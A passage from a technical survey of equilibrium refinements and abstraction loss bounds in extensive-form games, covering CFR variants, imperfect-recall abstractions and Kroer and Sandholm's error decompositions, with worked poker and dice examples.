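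A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in every proper subgame. According to lecture slides from MIT (2024), a proper subgame can start at any node if it does not cut through an information set. Other refinements also specify beliefs, which assign a probability to each node in every information set. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, use Giacomo Bonanno's definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires each player's strategy to be optimal at every information set given the beliefs there. The beliefs must follow Bayes' rule at information sets that play reaches, and elsewhere they must fit an ordering of the nodes by plausibility. Sequential equilibrium is a stronger concept that also requires the beliefs to be the limit of beliefs that Bayes' rule gives when every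 action has positive probability.

Kroer and Sandholm showed that self-trembling equilibrium is weaker than perfect Bayesian equilibrium by considering a dominated action, one that is worse than another action whatever the player believes. In a self-trembling equilibrium, a player may choose a dominated action at an information set that the opponents' strategies never lead to. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium excludes this because no belief could make the action optimal.

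*Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2017) gives the example of a zero-sum game in which player one can either end the game and receive 1 from player two, or hand the move to player two. Player two can then take 5 from player one or settle for 0. In one Nash equilibrium, player one ends the game immediately, and player two would settle for 0 if given the move. This is also a self-trembling equilibrium, because player two gets to move only if player one makes a mistake.

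Whether every perfect Bayesian equilibrium is self-trembling depends on the definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, and a player who cannot see it may either stop and receive 4, or continue and guess. The player receives 2 for correctly guessing heads, 3 for correctly guessing tails, and nothing for a wrong guess. After continuing, guessing heads is worth 1.8 on average and guessing tails 0.3, so the player should stop. Because play then never reaches the guess, Bonanno's definition allows the player to believe at that point that heads and tails are equally likely. Under that belief, guessing tails is worth 1.5 and guessing heads 1. "Stop, but guess tails after continuing" is therefore a perfect Bayesian equilibrium that is not self-trembling. Kroer and Sandholm's ordering requires a stricter reading, under which players learn nothing about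 the coin from their own mistakes.

With perfect recall, every sequential equilibrium is self-trembling, because all the nodes in a player's information set share the same past moves by that player. The probability of the player's own mistake therefore cancels out of Bayes' rule, and the belief stays at 0.9 for heads.

| Solution concept | May guess tails after one's own mistake | May settle for 0 after the opponent's mistake |
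|---|---|---|
| Nash | Yes | Yes |
| Subgame-perfect | Yes | No |
| Self-trembling | No | Yes |
| Perfect Bayesian (Bonanno) | Yes | No |
| Sequential | No | No |

Subgame perfection doesn't rule out guessing tails because the information set for the guess contains both outcomes of the toss, so no proper subgame begins after the toss. For the same reason, subgame perfection doesn't rule out folding the king in Kuhn poker.

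### What the bound says away from the equilibrium path

Subgame perfection carries over approximately when every proper subgame of the original game maps onto a subgame of the abstract game. A subgame-perfect equilibrium of the abstract game is a Nash equilibrium in each of these abstract subgames, so we can apply the theorem to one subgame at a time, as long as the lifted strategy is undivided within each. The lifted strategy is then an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium of the original game, with ε equal to the largest of the subgame bounds.

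That ε can be much larger than the bound for the whole game. If chance leads to a subgame with probability 0.01 and the payoff error inside it is 1, the subgame contributes 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 to the bound at the root, but the bound within the subgame is 2. The argument also applies only to finite games; with infinitely many actions, a subgame-perfect equilibrium may not exist.

Kroer and Sandholm's 2016 paper also has a result for approximate self-trembling equilibria. In an ε-self-trembling equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε at any information set that the other players' strategies reach. The theorem shows that a strategy profile with small regret at each information set of the abstract game is an ε-self-trembling equilibrium of the original game. Regret here is the gain from switching to the best single action, and ε is a sum of the regrets and the abstraction errors. CFR produces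 profiles of this kind.

The formula for ε weights each information set by the probability that chance and the other players lead there. Suppose the two games are identical and a strategy's only flaw is a regret of 5 at an information set I with π₋ᵢ(I) = 0.01. The formula gives ε = 0.05, but a player who has reached I can gain 5 by deviating. The inequality in the proof allows for this because it limits the gain at I to ε/π₋ᵢ(I), which equals ε only at the root. The theorem therefore limits a player's average loss over whole games, but its guarantee is weaker in rarely visited parts of the tree.

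Even a bound of zero does not guarantee that a player will answer an opponent's mistake well. In the zero-sum game above, player two loses 1 if player one plays correctly. If player one hands over the move by mistake, player two could take 5 but takes 0. As Kroer and colleagues point out, a Nash equilibrium guarantees only that a player does no worse than the value of the game, so the player may gain nothing beyond that value from an opponent's mistake. If player one makes this mistake once in a thousand games, player two's poor answer lowers its average payoff by only 0.005 per game, although it forgoes 5 each time the mistake occurs.

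### Computing refined equilibria

To respond well to mistakes, a player has to compute an equilibrium refinement. In 2016 Kroer and Sandholm thought this usually took too much computation in games large enough to need abstraction. The usual method requires every player to choose each action with at least some small probability ξ, so that play can reach every part of the game tree and a bad move anywhere lowers the player's expected payoff. As ξ shrinks to zero, the equilibria of these perturbed games approach an extensive-form perfect equilibrium, in which players allow for future mistakes by everyone, including themselves. A quasi-perfect equilibrium differs in that players allow only for their opponents' future mistakes.

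Kroer and colleagues adapted a fast iterative solver to perturbed games and tested it on Leduc 5, a small poker game with a ten-card deck. For each solution, they measured the most a player could gain at any single information set if play reached it. Without perturbation, both their solver and CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, left a maximum regret about a hundred times larger than the perturbed solver. The perturbed solver approached equilibrium in the unperturbed game just as quickly at first, but stopped improving once forced mistakes became the main source of loss. Values of ξ between 0.005 and 0.01 worked best. With 0.001, the solver was slow to improve play at rarely reached information sets, and with 0.05 or more, the forced mistakes caused high regret.

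*Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a variant of CFR that adjusts the perturbations as it runs, so ξ does not have to be fixed in advance. The paper proves that this variant converges to an extensive-form perfect equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The variant also uses the latest strategy, so it does not need to compute an average over all rounds.

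Konicki and colleagues changed CFR so that it updates beliefs along with strategies and minimises regret given those beliefs. They proved that it converges to a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. They also ran it on about 2,000 games that are not zero-sum, which the proof does not cover. In the smaller of two classes of these games, the worst regret at any information set averaged 0.0104 after 500 rounds and 0.0073 after 5,000, with payoffs of around 10. The algorithm was usually slower than ordinary CFR, but its running times were of the same order of magnitude. Since its beliefs at unreached information sets are uniform over the most plausible nodes, it could still settle on guessing tails in the coin game.

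Proper equilibrium is a stronger refinement, in which players may make mistakes but are much less likely to make the more harmful ones. In *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) proved that computing a normal-form proper equilibrium, which applies this idea to complete plans for the whole game, is in the same complexity class as computing a Nash equilibrium. The question had been open for almost two decades. The standard method sorts a player's complete plans by payoff, but the number of plans can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Zhang and colleagues found a way to compute the required best replies without sorting the plans. For two-player zero-sum games, this gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

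## Bounds when the small game makes players forget

Kroer and Sandholm's 2014 theorem requires players to have perfect recall in the abstract game, which limits how far the game can shrink. A player who forgets nothing needs a separate information set for every sequence of past observations and actions, and the number of these sequences grows exponentially with the number of moves. Many poker programs therefore solve abstract games with imperfect recall. Forgetting old details frees memory for finer distinctions in the current round, such as more groups of hands.

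Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues (2012) illustrate this with a game called die-roll poker in *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall*. Each player puts one chip in the pot and rolls a private six-sided die before each of two betting rounds. If nobody folds, the higher sum wins. In the second round, a player who remembers both rolls has 36 combinations to tell apart for each sequence of bets, while a player who remembers only their sum has 11. Remembering only the sum reduces the total number of actions across all information sets from 2,610 to 860. With five rolls, there would be 7,776 sequences of rolls but 26 sums.

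### What goes wrong when players forget

Suppose player one chooses left or right, forgets the choice, and then chooses again. Player two guesses left or right without seeing either choice. Player one wins 1 from player two if the two choices match and the guess is wrong, and otherwise nobody pays. If player one could remember the first choice, they could pick a side at random, repeat it, and win half the time.

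A behavioural strategy for the forgetful player consists of two numbers, the probability p of going left the first time and the probability q of going left the second time. Player one goes left twice with probability pq and right twice with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The smaller of these probabilities is at most 1/4, so player two can hold player one to at most 1/4 by guessing the likelier side. But against any fixed strategy of player two, player one can win at least half the time by choosing the less often guessed side twice. At a Nash equilibrium, player one's payoff would have to be at most 1/4 and at least 1/2, so this game has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, in *Combining Incremental Strategy Generation and Branch and Bound Search*, instead look for maxmin strategies, which have the best guaranteed payoff, 1/4 in this game.

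Good strategies are also hard to compute. The payoff in the guessing game contains pq, the product of two of player one's own probabilities. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, explain that finding an optimal strategy under imperfect recall is equivalent to maximising a polynomial of this kind, which is NP-hard even for a single player. In their tests, a commercial solver that guarantees a global optimum when it finishes finished only on tiny problems.

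CFR's usual guarantee fails too, because a player's overall regret can exceed the sum of the regrets at their information sets. CFR starts with every player choosing at random. In the guessing game, player one gains nothing by changing only one of the two choices, since the other still matches it half the time, and player two gains nothing by changing the guess. All the stored regrets are therefore zero, so CFR never changes the strategies. Player one keeps winning 1/4 per game, although going left both times would win 1/2.

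### Merges that keep regrets in proportion

Lanctot and colleagues identified a class of imperfect-recall games in which CFR still works. They compared the abstract game with a perfect-recall refinement, which has the same tree but splits the information sets so that players forget nothing. This refinement is usually the original game.

Suppose the abstract game merges two of player i's original information sets, I and J. The abstract game is well-formed if, for every such pair, each leaf below I can be matched with a leaf below J so that:

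1. player i's payoff at the leaf below I is k times the payoff at its partner;
2. the probability of chance's moves on the way to the leaf below I is ℓ times the probability for its partner;
3. the other players pass through the same abstract information sets and take the same actions on the way to both leaves;
4. from I and J onwards, player i also passes through the same abstract information sets and takes the same actions.

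The constants k and ℓ may differ between pairs of information sets, but not between leaves below the same pair. In die-roll poker, for example, a player may have rolled 1 then 5, or 4 then 2. Matching leaves that have the same bets and the same opponent rolls satisfies all four conditions, with k = ℓ = 1.

At a merged information set, CFR stores the sum of the regrets at the original sets. In the low-card version of Kuhn poker, the gain from betting with the jack and the loss from betting with the queen can cancel in this sum, so CFR can fail to find the profitable bluff. In a well-formed game, the positive regrets at I are kℓ times those at J, so they cannot cancel. Reducing the sum therefore reduces the regret at every original set. Since the original game has perfect recall, small regrets at all its information sets imply a small overall regret.

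The resulting theorem limits a player's average regret in the original game after T rounds to

Δ·K·√A/√T, where K = Σ over abstract information sets of the largest kℓ.

This is CFR's usual bound, with K in place of the number of the player's information sets. In die-roll poker, K is the number of abstract information sets, which is smaller than the number in the full game, so the guarantee is better than the one for CFR on the full game.

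A skew well-formed game relaxes the condition on payoffs, so that matched payoffs need to be proportional only to within δ. The bound on average regret then gains the term

Σ over abstract information sets of (number of original sets merged) × (largest δℓ).

Running CFR longer does not shrink this term. The term equals 1 if a player's merges cover 100 original information sets and the largest δℓ at each merged set is 0.01.

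Lanctot and colleagues tested CFR on abstractions inside and outside these classes, and measured regret in the original games. The games included phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players do not see each other's moves and learn that a square is taken only when they try to take it, and Bluff, in which players bid on hidden dice.

| Game | What players forget | Well-formed? | Memory saved |
|---|---|---|---|
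| Die-roll poker | Separate rolls, but not their sum | Yes | 67% |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | Order of failed attempts within a turn | Yes | 20% |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | Order of successful moves | No | 87% |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | Order of all moves | No | 99.6% |
| Bluff | All but the last eight bids | No | 85% |
| Bluff | All but the last bid | No | 99.99% |

In the well-formed games, CFR reached the same regret as on the full game. Lanctot and colleagues also added a bonus for an even second roll to die-roll poker, which makes the game skew well-formed. Regret rose with the size of the bonus but stayed far below the bound. In phantom tic-tac-toe, the abstractions that were not well-formed left some regret that further rounds did not remove. When players in Bluff remembered eight bids, regret was only very slightly higher after millions of rounds.

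CFR can therefore do well with merges that the theorem does not cover, but it can also fail. Lanctot and colleagues constructed a game that violates only the third condition, and in which CFR stops changing its strategies while player one still has a constant regret.

### Allowing chance probabilities to differ

The condition on chance is so strict that it may rule out every merge in a game whose chance probabilities all differ slightly. Kroer and Sandholm removed it in their 2016 paper and called the resulting class chance-relaxed skew well-formed games. The conditions on the players' actions remain, and differences in chance probability become error terms.

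The second round of die-roll poker shows what each class allows:

| Proposed merge | Well-formed | Skew well-formed | Chance-relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls of 1, 5 and 4, 2 after the same bets | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The same rolls, with a bonus for an even second roll | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| A sum of 6 and a sum of 7 after the same bets | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
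| Rolls of 1, 5 and 4, 2 when the players' dice are correlated | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| The same rolls after a raise and after a call by the opponent | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

All three classes forbid the last merge because a raise is evidence about the opponent's roll. If the opponent raises mostly with a 5 or a 6, a player who forgets the raise loses information about that roll. How much they lose depends on the opponent's strategy, so nobody can measure it before solving the game. Kroer and Sandholm note that an opponent's action is allowed to differ if it lies on the path to every node in the information set, because it then does not affect which node is likelier.

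For two merged sets I and J, they define three errors:

- The payoff error ε^R(s) is the difference between matched payoffs below a node s, combined up the tree as in the 2014 theorem.
- The transition error ε⁰(s) is the difference in the probabilities of chance's later moves, multiplied by the largest payoff below s.
- The distribution error ε^D is the difference in how likely chance makes each node within I and its partner within J, multiplied by the largest payoff below that node and added up over the nodes.

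Payoffs at one set can first be multiplied by a constant, as in the earlier classes. Kroer and Sandholm's theorem then covers any Nash equilibrium of the abstract game, however it was found. In the original game it is an ε-Nash equilibrium, where ε is the largest value over players i of

max Σ_I π₋ᵢ(I) · max_J [ 2 Σ_{s∈I} (π(s)/π(I)) · (ε⁰(s) + ε^R(s)) + ε^D ].

The outer maximum is over player i's action sequences. The sum covers the original information sets those actions can lead to, and J ranges over the sets merged with I. As before, π₋ᵢ leaves out player i's moves, while π includes them.

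For the low-regret profiles in their result on approximate self-trembling equilibria, this bound also includes the regrets at the abstract information sets. That version is more useful in practice because CFR can find such profiles, whereas a Nash equilibrium may not exist, and Kroer and Sandholm knew of no good algorithm for finding one.

Imperfect recall complicates the proof because a player's earlier actions affect how likely each of the merged sets is. But the regret at a merged set is a weighted average of the regrets at the original sets, so whatever the weights, at least one original set has a regret no higher than this average. The three errors limit how much higher the regret can be at any other set in the merge. The payoff and transition errors count twice because regret is the difference between two payoffs, and both may be wrong. The proof then works up the tree as it does for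 perfect recall.

### A merge that costs a quarter of a point

Suppose a player sees a red or a black card, each with probability 1/2, and may stay or leave with nothing. A player who stays forgets the colour and then chooses between a guaranteed 4.5 and a gamble that pays 10 if a hidden coin shows heads. The coin shows heads with probability 0.5 after a red card and 0.4 after a black one.

Lanctot and colleagues' conditions forbid this merge. Heads is 1.25 times as likely after red as after black, but tails is 0.83 times as likely, so no single ℓ fits both. The chance-relaxed class allows the merge, with a distribution error of 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 1.45. The 4.5 is the most the player can earn when the coin shows tails. The other errors are zero, so the bound is also 1.45.

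In the abstract game, the gamble yields 4.5 on average, and always gambling is an optimal strategy. A player who remembered the colour would gamble only after red and earn 4.75 on average. The actual loss is 0.25, about a sixth of the bound.

Weighting errors by their probability also makes the measure more sensible for poker. Kroer and Sandholm compare a pair of aces with pairs of kings and twos. If only the largest possible payoff difference counted, aces would be as far from kings as from twos, because in both cases some opposing hand loses to aces but beats the other pair. Far fewer opposing hands do this for kings than for twos, so the average difference from aces is much smaller for kings.

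### Merging as a clustering problem

Deciding whether an abstraction with a given number of information sets can achieve a given bound is NP-complete, even with one player and a tree of height two. Kroer and Sandholm therefore looked at merging information sets within a single level of the tree. If the conditions allow every merge at that level, the task becomes a clustering problem, where the distance between two information sets is the amount that merging them adds to the bound.

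If payoffs are not rescaled, these distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so the distance between two information sets is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. If only the players' actions determine which information set comes next, the bound depends on the largest distance within any group. A 1985 algorithm by Teofilo Gonzalez then finds groups whose largest distance is at most twice the smallest possible. If chance determines the information set, the bound instead uses a weighted sum of each set's largest distance to another in its group. Kroer and Sandholm knew of no earlier work on clustering with this objective.

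Rescaling breaks the triangle inequality. For example, three information sets might have payoffs (1, 2), (5, 11) and (10, 23) at their two leaves. Multiplying the first by 5 gives (5, 10), which differs from the second by 1 at one leaf. Multiplying the second by 2 gives (10, 22), which differs from the third by 1 at one leaf. But multiplying the first by 10 gives (10, 20), which differs from the third by 3 at one leaf, more than the other two differences combined.

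The factor of two also applies to only one level. Merges at one level determine which merges the conditions allow at the next, so choosing the best groups level by level may not give the best abstraction overall.

Kroer and Sandholm used an integer program to find the best way to group the 36 pairs of rolls in the second round of die-roll poker. With one or two groups, the bound was larger than the largest payoff in the game. With eight groups, it was below the loss from always folding, and with eleven, one for each possible sum, it was zero.

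The next experiments used four-sided dice and correlated the two players' rolls, with a parameter c between 0 and 0.07. CFR still performed well on the best abstractions. Even at the highest c, the two players' regrets in the original game totalled only about 0.25, compared with 1 for always folding. Across these games, the bound ranged from about equal to the remaining regret to roughly a hundred times larger. However, the strength of the correlation is uncertain because the paper's formula gives rolls of 1 and 4 a negative probability once c exceeds about 0.02.

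### Refining a coarse abstraction while solving it

The merges in these classes are safe but often save little memory. Another approach allows any merge at first, then undoes those that cause problems. Čermák, Bošanský and Lisý (2017) did this for two-player zero-sum games with the FPIRA algorithm, in *An Algorithm for Constructing and Solving Imperfect Recall Abstractions*. By default, the improved 2018 version starts by merging all of a player's information sets that have the same number of available actions and come after the same number of that player's moves. Users can also supply a different starting abstraction.

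FPIRA builds on fictitious play, in which players take turns to find a best reply to the opponent's average strategy and add it to their own average. It computes each best reply in the original game and splits merged information sets in two cases:

1. The best reply requires different actions at the original sets. Starting from the low-card version of Kuhn poker, for example, a best reply may bet with the jack and check with the queen, so FPIRA separates the two cards.
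2. Updating the average strategy in the abstract game would change what some strategy of the opponent earns, compared with the same update in the original game.

These splits ensure that, after every round, the average strategies are exactly as exploitable as those from fictitious play on the original game, given the same starting strategies and tie-breaking rule. FPIRA therefore converges to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. In 2017 it solved a simplified poker game with 700,000 information sets using an abstraction with 1.8% as many.

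Čermák and colleagues added a second algorithm, CFR+IRA, in 2018. It runs CFR+ on the abstract game and tracks separate regrets for a small sample of the original information sets. If the regret at a sampled set falls too slowly, CFR+IRA removes that set from its group. A faster heuristic also separates information sets whose best actions differ in the current round.

The heuristic alone is not enough. Suppose two merged sets have actions c and d. In odd rounds, d earns 1 at the first set and 10 at the second, while c earns nothing. In even rounds, c earns 10 at the first set and 1 at the second, while d earns nothing. The same action is better at both sets in every round, so the heuristic never separates them. The player ends up mixing c and d equally, which earns 2.75 on average at each set. Always playing c at the first set and d at the second would earn an average of 5 at each.

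CFR+IRA's regret falls in proportion to 1/∛T with high probability, compared with 1/√T for CFR. But the constant in this guarantee grows exponentially with the number of information sets and exceeds 10¹⁰ for a game with 100 of them. The stopping rule gives a more useful guarantee, because both algorithms compute best replies in the original game and stop only when the two players' possible gains add up to less than a chosen ε.

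Čermák and colleagues compared the algorithms with a double oracle method, which starts with a few actions and adds others when a best reply uses them. The test games were a pursuit on a graph, a card game with hidden bids, and a poker game with twelve cards. The table gives the share of the original information sets that each method needed to bring the sum of the two players' possible gains down to 0.05.

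| Game | Approximate original size | CFR+IRA | FPIRA | Double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, 5 moves | 10⁴ | 9.5% | 19.6% | 24.0% |
| Hidden bids, 5 cards | 10⁴ | 3.1% | 15.6% | 17.2% |
| Poker, smaller version | 10⁴ | 14.9% | 42.9% | 47.8% |
| Pursuit, 6 moves | 10⁵ | 2.0% | Too slow | 13.3% |
| Hidden bids, 6 cards | 10⁵ | 2.4% | Too slow | 12.0% |
| Poker, larger version | 10⁵ | 0.9% | Too slow | 4.0% |

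CFR+IRA saves memory rather than time. The double oracle method took 19 seconds and 1 GB of memory to bring the possible gains down to 0.01 in the smaller pursuit game. CFR+IRA used 38 MB but took 38 or 200 seconds, depending on how many extra regrets it tracked. Čermák, Lisý and Bošanský (2018) acknowledge in *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* that both algorithms must traverse the whole original tree, which rules them out for games as large as no-limit Texas hold'em. The size of the final abstraction is also impossible to know beforehand.

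### Merging information leaves every action in place

These results all concern merging information sets, which leaves every action available. If a player may bet any amount in an interval, merging information sets still leaves infinitely many bets, so these results alone do not cover discretising the interval.

Kroer and Sandholm suggest abstracting the game in two steps. A perfect-recall abstraction first removes the unwanted actions, and the 2014 theorem bounds the loss. An imperfect-recall abstraction of that smaller game then merges information sets, and the 2016 theorem bounds the further loss. The sum of the two bounds is a bound for the whole procedure, although they expect a direct comparison of the original game with the final one would give a tighter bound. In 2016 they left open whether bounds for continuous actions could be extended to games with imperfect recall.

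## An exact account of the loss, and games where similar payoffs are not enough

A designer may remove actions from a game and then make the players forget some information. The 2014 and 2016 theorems bound the losses from these two changes separately, while Kroer and Sandholm's 2018 framework analyses them together. Its main theorems also drop the requirement that the opponents' past moves match in situations that the abstraction merges. The best heuristic abstractions used in practice do not meet that requirement. However, the formula for the loss contains the players' strategies, so nobody can evaluate it before solving the abstract game.

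### A third game between the two

The framework places a third game, a perfect-recall refinement of the abstract game, between the original and abstract games. The refinement keeps the abstract game's tree, chance probabilities and payoffs, so it can differ from the original game. It is used only in the analysis, and nobody has to solve it.

Kroer and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which chance picks one of three subtrees, each with probability 1/3. Player one then moves, followed by player two, who knows the subtree but not player one's move. The second and third subtrees are the same, except that some payoffs in the third are higher by ε. The refinement deletes the third subtree and adds its probability to the second, which now has probability 2/3. The abstract game then merges player two's information sets in the two remaining subtrees.

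The difference between the original game and the refinement is the mapping error, and the difference between the refinement and the abstract game is the partition error. In Kuhn poker, merging bets of 1 and 1.01 chips causes only mapping error. Telling players only that their card is "low" when it is a jack or a queen, without changing the game tree, causes only partition error, because the refinement is then the original game.

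### Passing the mapping error up the tree

Write V(I) for player i's counterfactual value at an original information set I, and W(f(I)) for the value at the set in the refinement that I maps to. The mapping error M(I) is the difference between them, and it has four parts:

M(I) = Σ_a σ(I, a) · [ Σ_z π₋ᵢ(z) (u(z) − u′(z′)) + Σ_z′ d(z′) u′(z′) + Σ_J π₋ᵢ(J) M(J) + Σ_J′ d(J′) W(J′) ].

Here z ranges over the leaves that play may reach before player i moves again, and J over player i's possible next information sets. Their images in the refinement are z′ and J′. All probabilities are conditional on player i being at I and taking action a. The surplus d(z′) is the total probability in the original game of the leaves that map to z′, minus the probability of z′ in the abstract game, and d(J′) is defined the same way for information sets. The four parts are differences in payoffs, differences in the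 probabilities of leaves, errors from later decisions, and differences in the probabilities of reaching those decisions.

Kroer and Sandholm's first lemma states that, given a bound on V(J) − W(f(J)) at every next information set J, replacing M(J) with those bounds gives a bound on V(I) − W(f(I)). If the bounds at the later sets are exact, so is the new one. Working up from the last decisions therefore gives V = W + M at the root.

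The terms keep their signs, so if an abstract payoff is 0.1 too high in one case and 0.1 too low in an equally likely one, the two errors cancel. In the earlier theorems, which used absolute values, both errors would count.

The lemma also applies to lifted strategies that the 2014 theorem excludes. In the version of Kuhn poker with two bet sizes, player one could reveal their card by betting 1.01 with the king and 1 with the jack. Suppose player two has the queen and faces a bet of 1. In the abstract game, the bet comes from a king with probability 3/4 and from a jack with probability 1/4. In the original game it always comes from a jack, so the surplus is −3/4 for the king and +3/4 for the jack. Calling loses 2 chips to the king and wins 2 from the jack, so its mapping error is

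(−3/4)(−2) + (3/4)(2) = 3 chips.

Player two reaches this information set with probability 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18. Multiplying that probability by the gain there gives 1/6 of a chip per hand, almost all of the 0.17 chips that player two can gain. The 0.01 difference in payoffs accounts for less than a thousandth of a chip.

### Adding the partition error

Let I′ be the abstract information set that contains f(I). The partition error for an abstract strategy τ is the value at the finer set minus the value at the merged one:

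P(I, τ) = W(f(I)) − W(I′), when the player uses τ.

Kroer and Sandholm also allow multiplying the merged value by a constant first, as in the earlier classes of imperfect-recall games. The examples here use the unscaled value.

Their Theorem 1 starts from an ε′-Nash equilibrium σ′ of the abstract game and any lifted version σ of it. Let β be a best reply for player i to σ in the original game. Player i cannot in general use β in the abstract game, because β may prescribe different actions at information sets that the abstract game merges. The proof therefore builds an abstract strategy τ from it. At each merged set, τ copies what β does at one of the original sets, chosen so that τ earns as much as possible. Write τ_I for the same strategy with the moves at I′ copied from I instead. Player i's gain from deviating to β is then at most

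ε′ + M(β) − M(σ) + Σ_I π_β(I) · [ P(I, τ_I) − P(I, τ) ],

where M(β) and M(σ) are the mapping errors at the root and π_β(I) is the probability of reaching I when player i plays β.

The proof follows the payoff of β from the original game to the abstract one and back:

1. M(β) converts the payoff of β in the original game into a payoff in the refinement.
2. The partition errors relate this to the payoff of τ in the abstract game.
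3. Since σ′ is an ε′-Nash equilibrium, τ earns at most ε′ more than player i's strategy in σ′.
4. M(σ) converts the payoff of σ′ back into that of the lifted strategy.

The low-card version of Kuhn poker illustrates the partition terms. In the equilibrium where player one always checks, player one's best reply is to bet with the jack and check with the queen. With a "low" card, both moves are worth −½, so τ may copy either, and we let it check. With the jack, checking is worth −1 and betting −½. The partition error is therefore −½ for checking and 0 for betting, a difference of ½. Player one holds the jack one time in three, so the formula gives 1/6 of a chip, which is exactly what player one can gain. The 2014 bound for this game was 4/3.

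In the three-state guessing game with the wrong probabilities, the formula also gives the actual loss, about 3.2, whereas the 2014 bound is 10.2. All of the loss in this game is mapping error.

Kroer and Sandholm call this an exact decomposition, and the identities for M and P are exact, but the sum in the theorem can exceed the loss. Suppose two states are equally likely, action x yields 2 in the first state, action y yields 1 in the second, and both yield 0 otherwise. A player who cannot see the state always takes x and gets 1 on average, while a player who can see it gets 1.5, so the loss is ½. The formula gives ½ × [(1 − ½) − (0 − 1)] = ¾. The extra ¼ arises because the proof uses only the fact that y is no better than x in the abstract game, when y is actually worth ½ less.

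Theorem 1 also requires the abstract game to be acyclic. Suppose chance decides whether a player answers question A or question B first, and at each question the player forgets whether they have already answered the other. The information set for A then comes before the one for B in some plays and after it in others. The proof proceeds from the last information set to the first, which is impossible without a consistent order.

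### Approximate equilibria of the abstract game

The earlier proofs do not cover approximate equilibria, because each step of the induction needs a bound on the regret at an information set, and an ε-Nash equilibrium does not provide a useful one.

For example, a player may stop and receive 1, or continue and then go left for 1 or right for nothing. Suppose the player stops with probability 0.99, but always goes right after continuing. The strategy earns 0.99 and the best possible payoff is 1, so it is a 0.01-Nash equilibrium. At the second decision, however, the regret is 1. If the abstract game is an exact copy of the original, the 2016 theorem adds this to the regret of 0.01 at the first decision and gives a bound of 1.01. The bound is this large because the theorem leaves the player's own moves out of the weights, so the regret of 1 is not multiplied by the 0.01 probability that the player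 continues.

Theorem 1 gives 0.01. Its proof uses the equilibrium property only in step 3, to compare the payoffs of two strategies for the whole game, so it needs no bound on the regret at any single information set. The solver's ε′ adds to the abstraction error. In the version of Kuhn poker with two bet sizes, an undivided lifted strategy made from an exact equilibrium of the abstract game is within 0.02 chips of equilibrium. If the solver stops at a 0.005-Nash equilibrium instead, the bound is 0.025 chips.

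A second theorem covers strategies with a known limit r(I′) on the regret at each merged information set, such as those from CFR. The gain from deviating is at most

M(β) − M(σ) + Σ_I π_β(I) · [ r(I′) + P(I, σ′_I) − P(I, σ′) ],

where σ′_I is σ′ with player i's moves at I′ copied from β's moves at I. In the stopping game there are two equally good replies, and this formula gives a different result for each. If β stops, play never reaches the second decision and the result is 0.01. If β continues and goes left, the result is 1.01. Theorem 1 gives 0.01 in both cases.

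### A formula that needs the best reply

Both theorems are ex post, because their formulas depend on the strategies the players use and on a best reply in the original game. Finding that best reply normally means searching the original game, and anyone who has done so can compute the loss without either theorem. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) measures the quality of an information abstraction this way, by computing an exact best reply to the lifted strategy in the original game. The decomposition also shows where the loss arises, for example when a player holding a queen faces a bet of 1 chip.

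Referees for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, disagreed about how important this result is. One asked whether it could help decide which information sets to merge. Another found it rather trivial that a limit on the difference in value for every pair of strategies also limits the gain from deviating. A third considered the paper a major contribution but wanted to see the bounds applied to a specific example.

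Kroer and Sandholm add an assumption about probabilities to obtain a bound that does not depend on the best reply. For mapping error, the other players' moves must contribute equally to the probability of reaching matched leaves and information sets in the two games. For partition error, the players' moves must contribute equally at a merged set and at each of its parts. The remaining differences in probability then come from chance. The bound takes the maximum over player i's pure strategies, which fix one action at every information set. It counts the errors twice because M(β) and −M(σ) can each be as large as that maximum.

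With this assumption, the framework recovers the earlier results for stochastic games, perfect recall and imperfect recall, and tightens several of them. The assumption is weaker than requiring the opponents to have taken the same actions. Suppose an opponent raises equally often with every die roll and plays the same way after a raise as after a call. The raise then gives no information about the roll, so the probabilities can match even though the actions differ. But whether they match depends on the opponent's strategy, and one of the NIPS referees considered exact equality of probabilities a very strong condition.

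### How the payoff term grows

The earlier bounds differ greatly in how many times they count the same payoff error. Suppose a player has 1,000 information sets and passes through ten of them in any one play of the game, and the payoff error is 0.01 at every leaf. Suppose also that an imperfect-recall abstraction merges each of these sets with others, and that chance probabilities match exactly.

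| Theorem | Abstract game | What the payoff term grows with | Payoff term in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanctot and colleagues, 2012 | Skew well-formed | Number of information sets | 10 |
| Kroer and Sandholm, 2016 | Chance-relaxed skew well-formed | The player's moves in one play of the game | 0.2 |
| Kroer and Sandholm, 2014 | Perfect recall | Neither | 0.02 |

The last figure is for a perfect-recall abstraction with the same payoff error. The number of information sets can grow exponentially with the height of the tree, so the second row can be an exponential improvement on the first.

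The two kinds of error in the 2018 framework explain the remaining factor of ten. Mapping error counts a difference in payoff once, at the player's last decision before the leaf, and passes it up the tree. Partition error compares the values of whole subtrees at every merged set, so it counts the same difference again at each one on the way to the leaf. Kroer and Sandholm accordingly noted in 2016 that their earlier bound was tighter for perfect-recall abstractions.

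### An opponent who can still see the difference

Without the assumption about probabilities, similar payoffs and chance moves do not guarantee a small loss. Kroer and Sandholm prove this with two small games in which the abstraction merges one player's information sets while the other player still sees all the relevant information.

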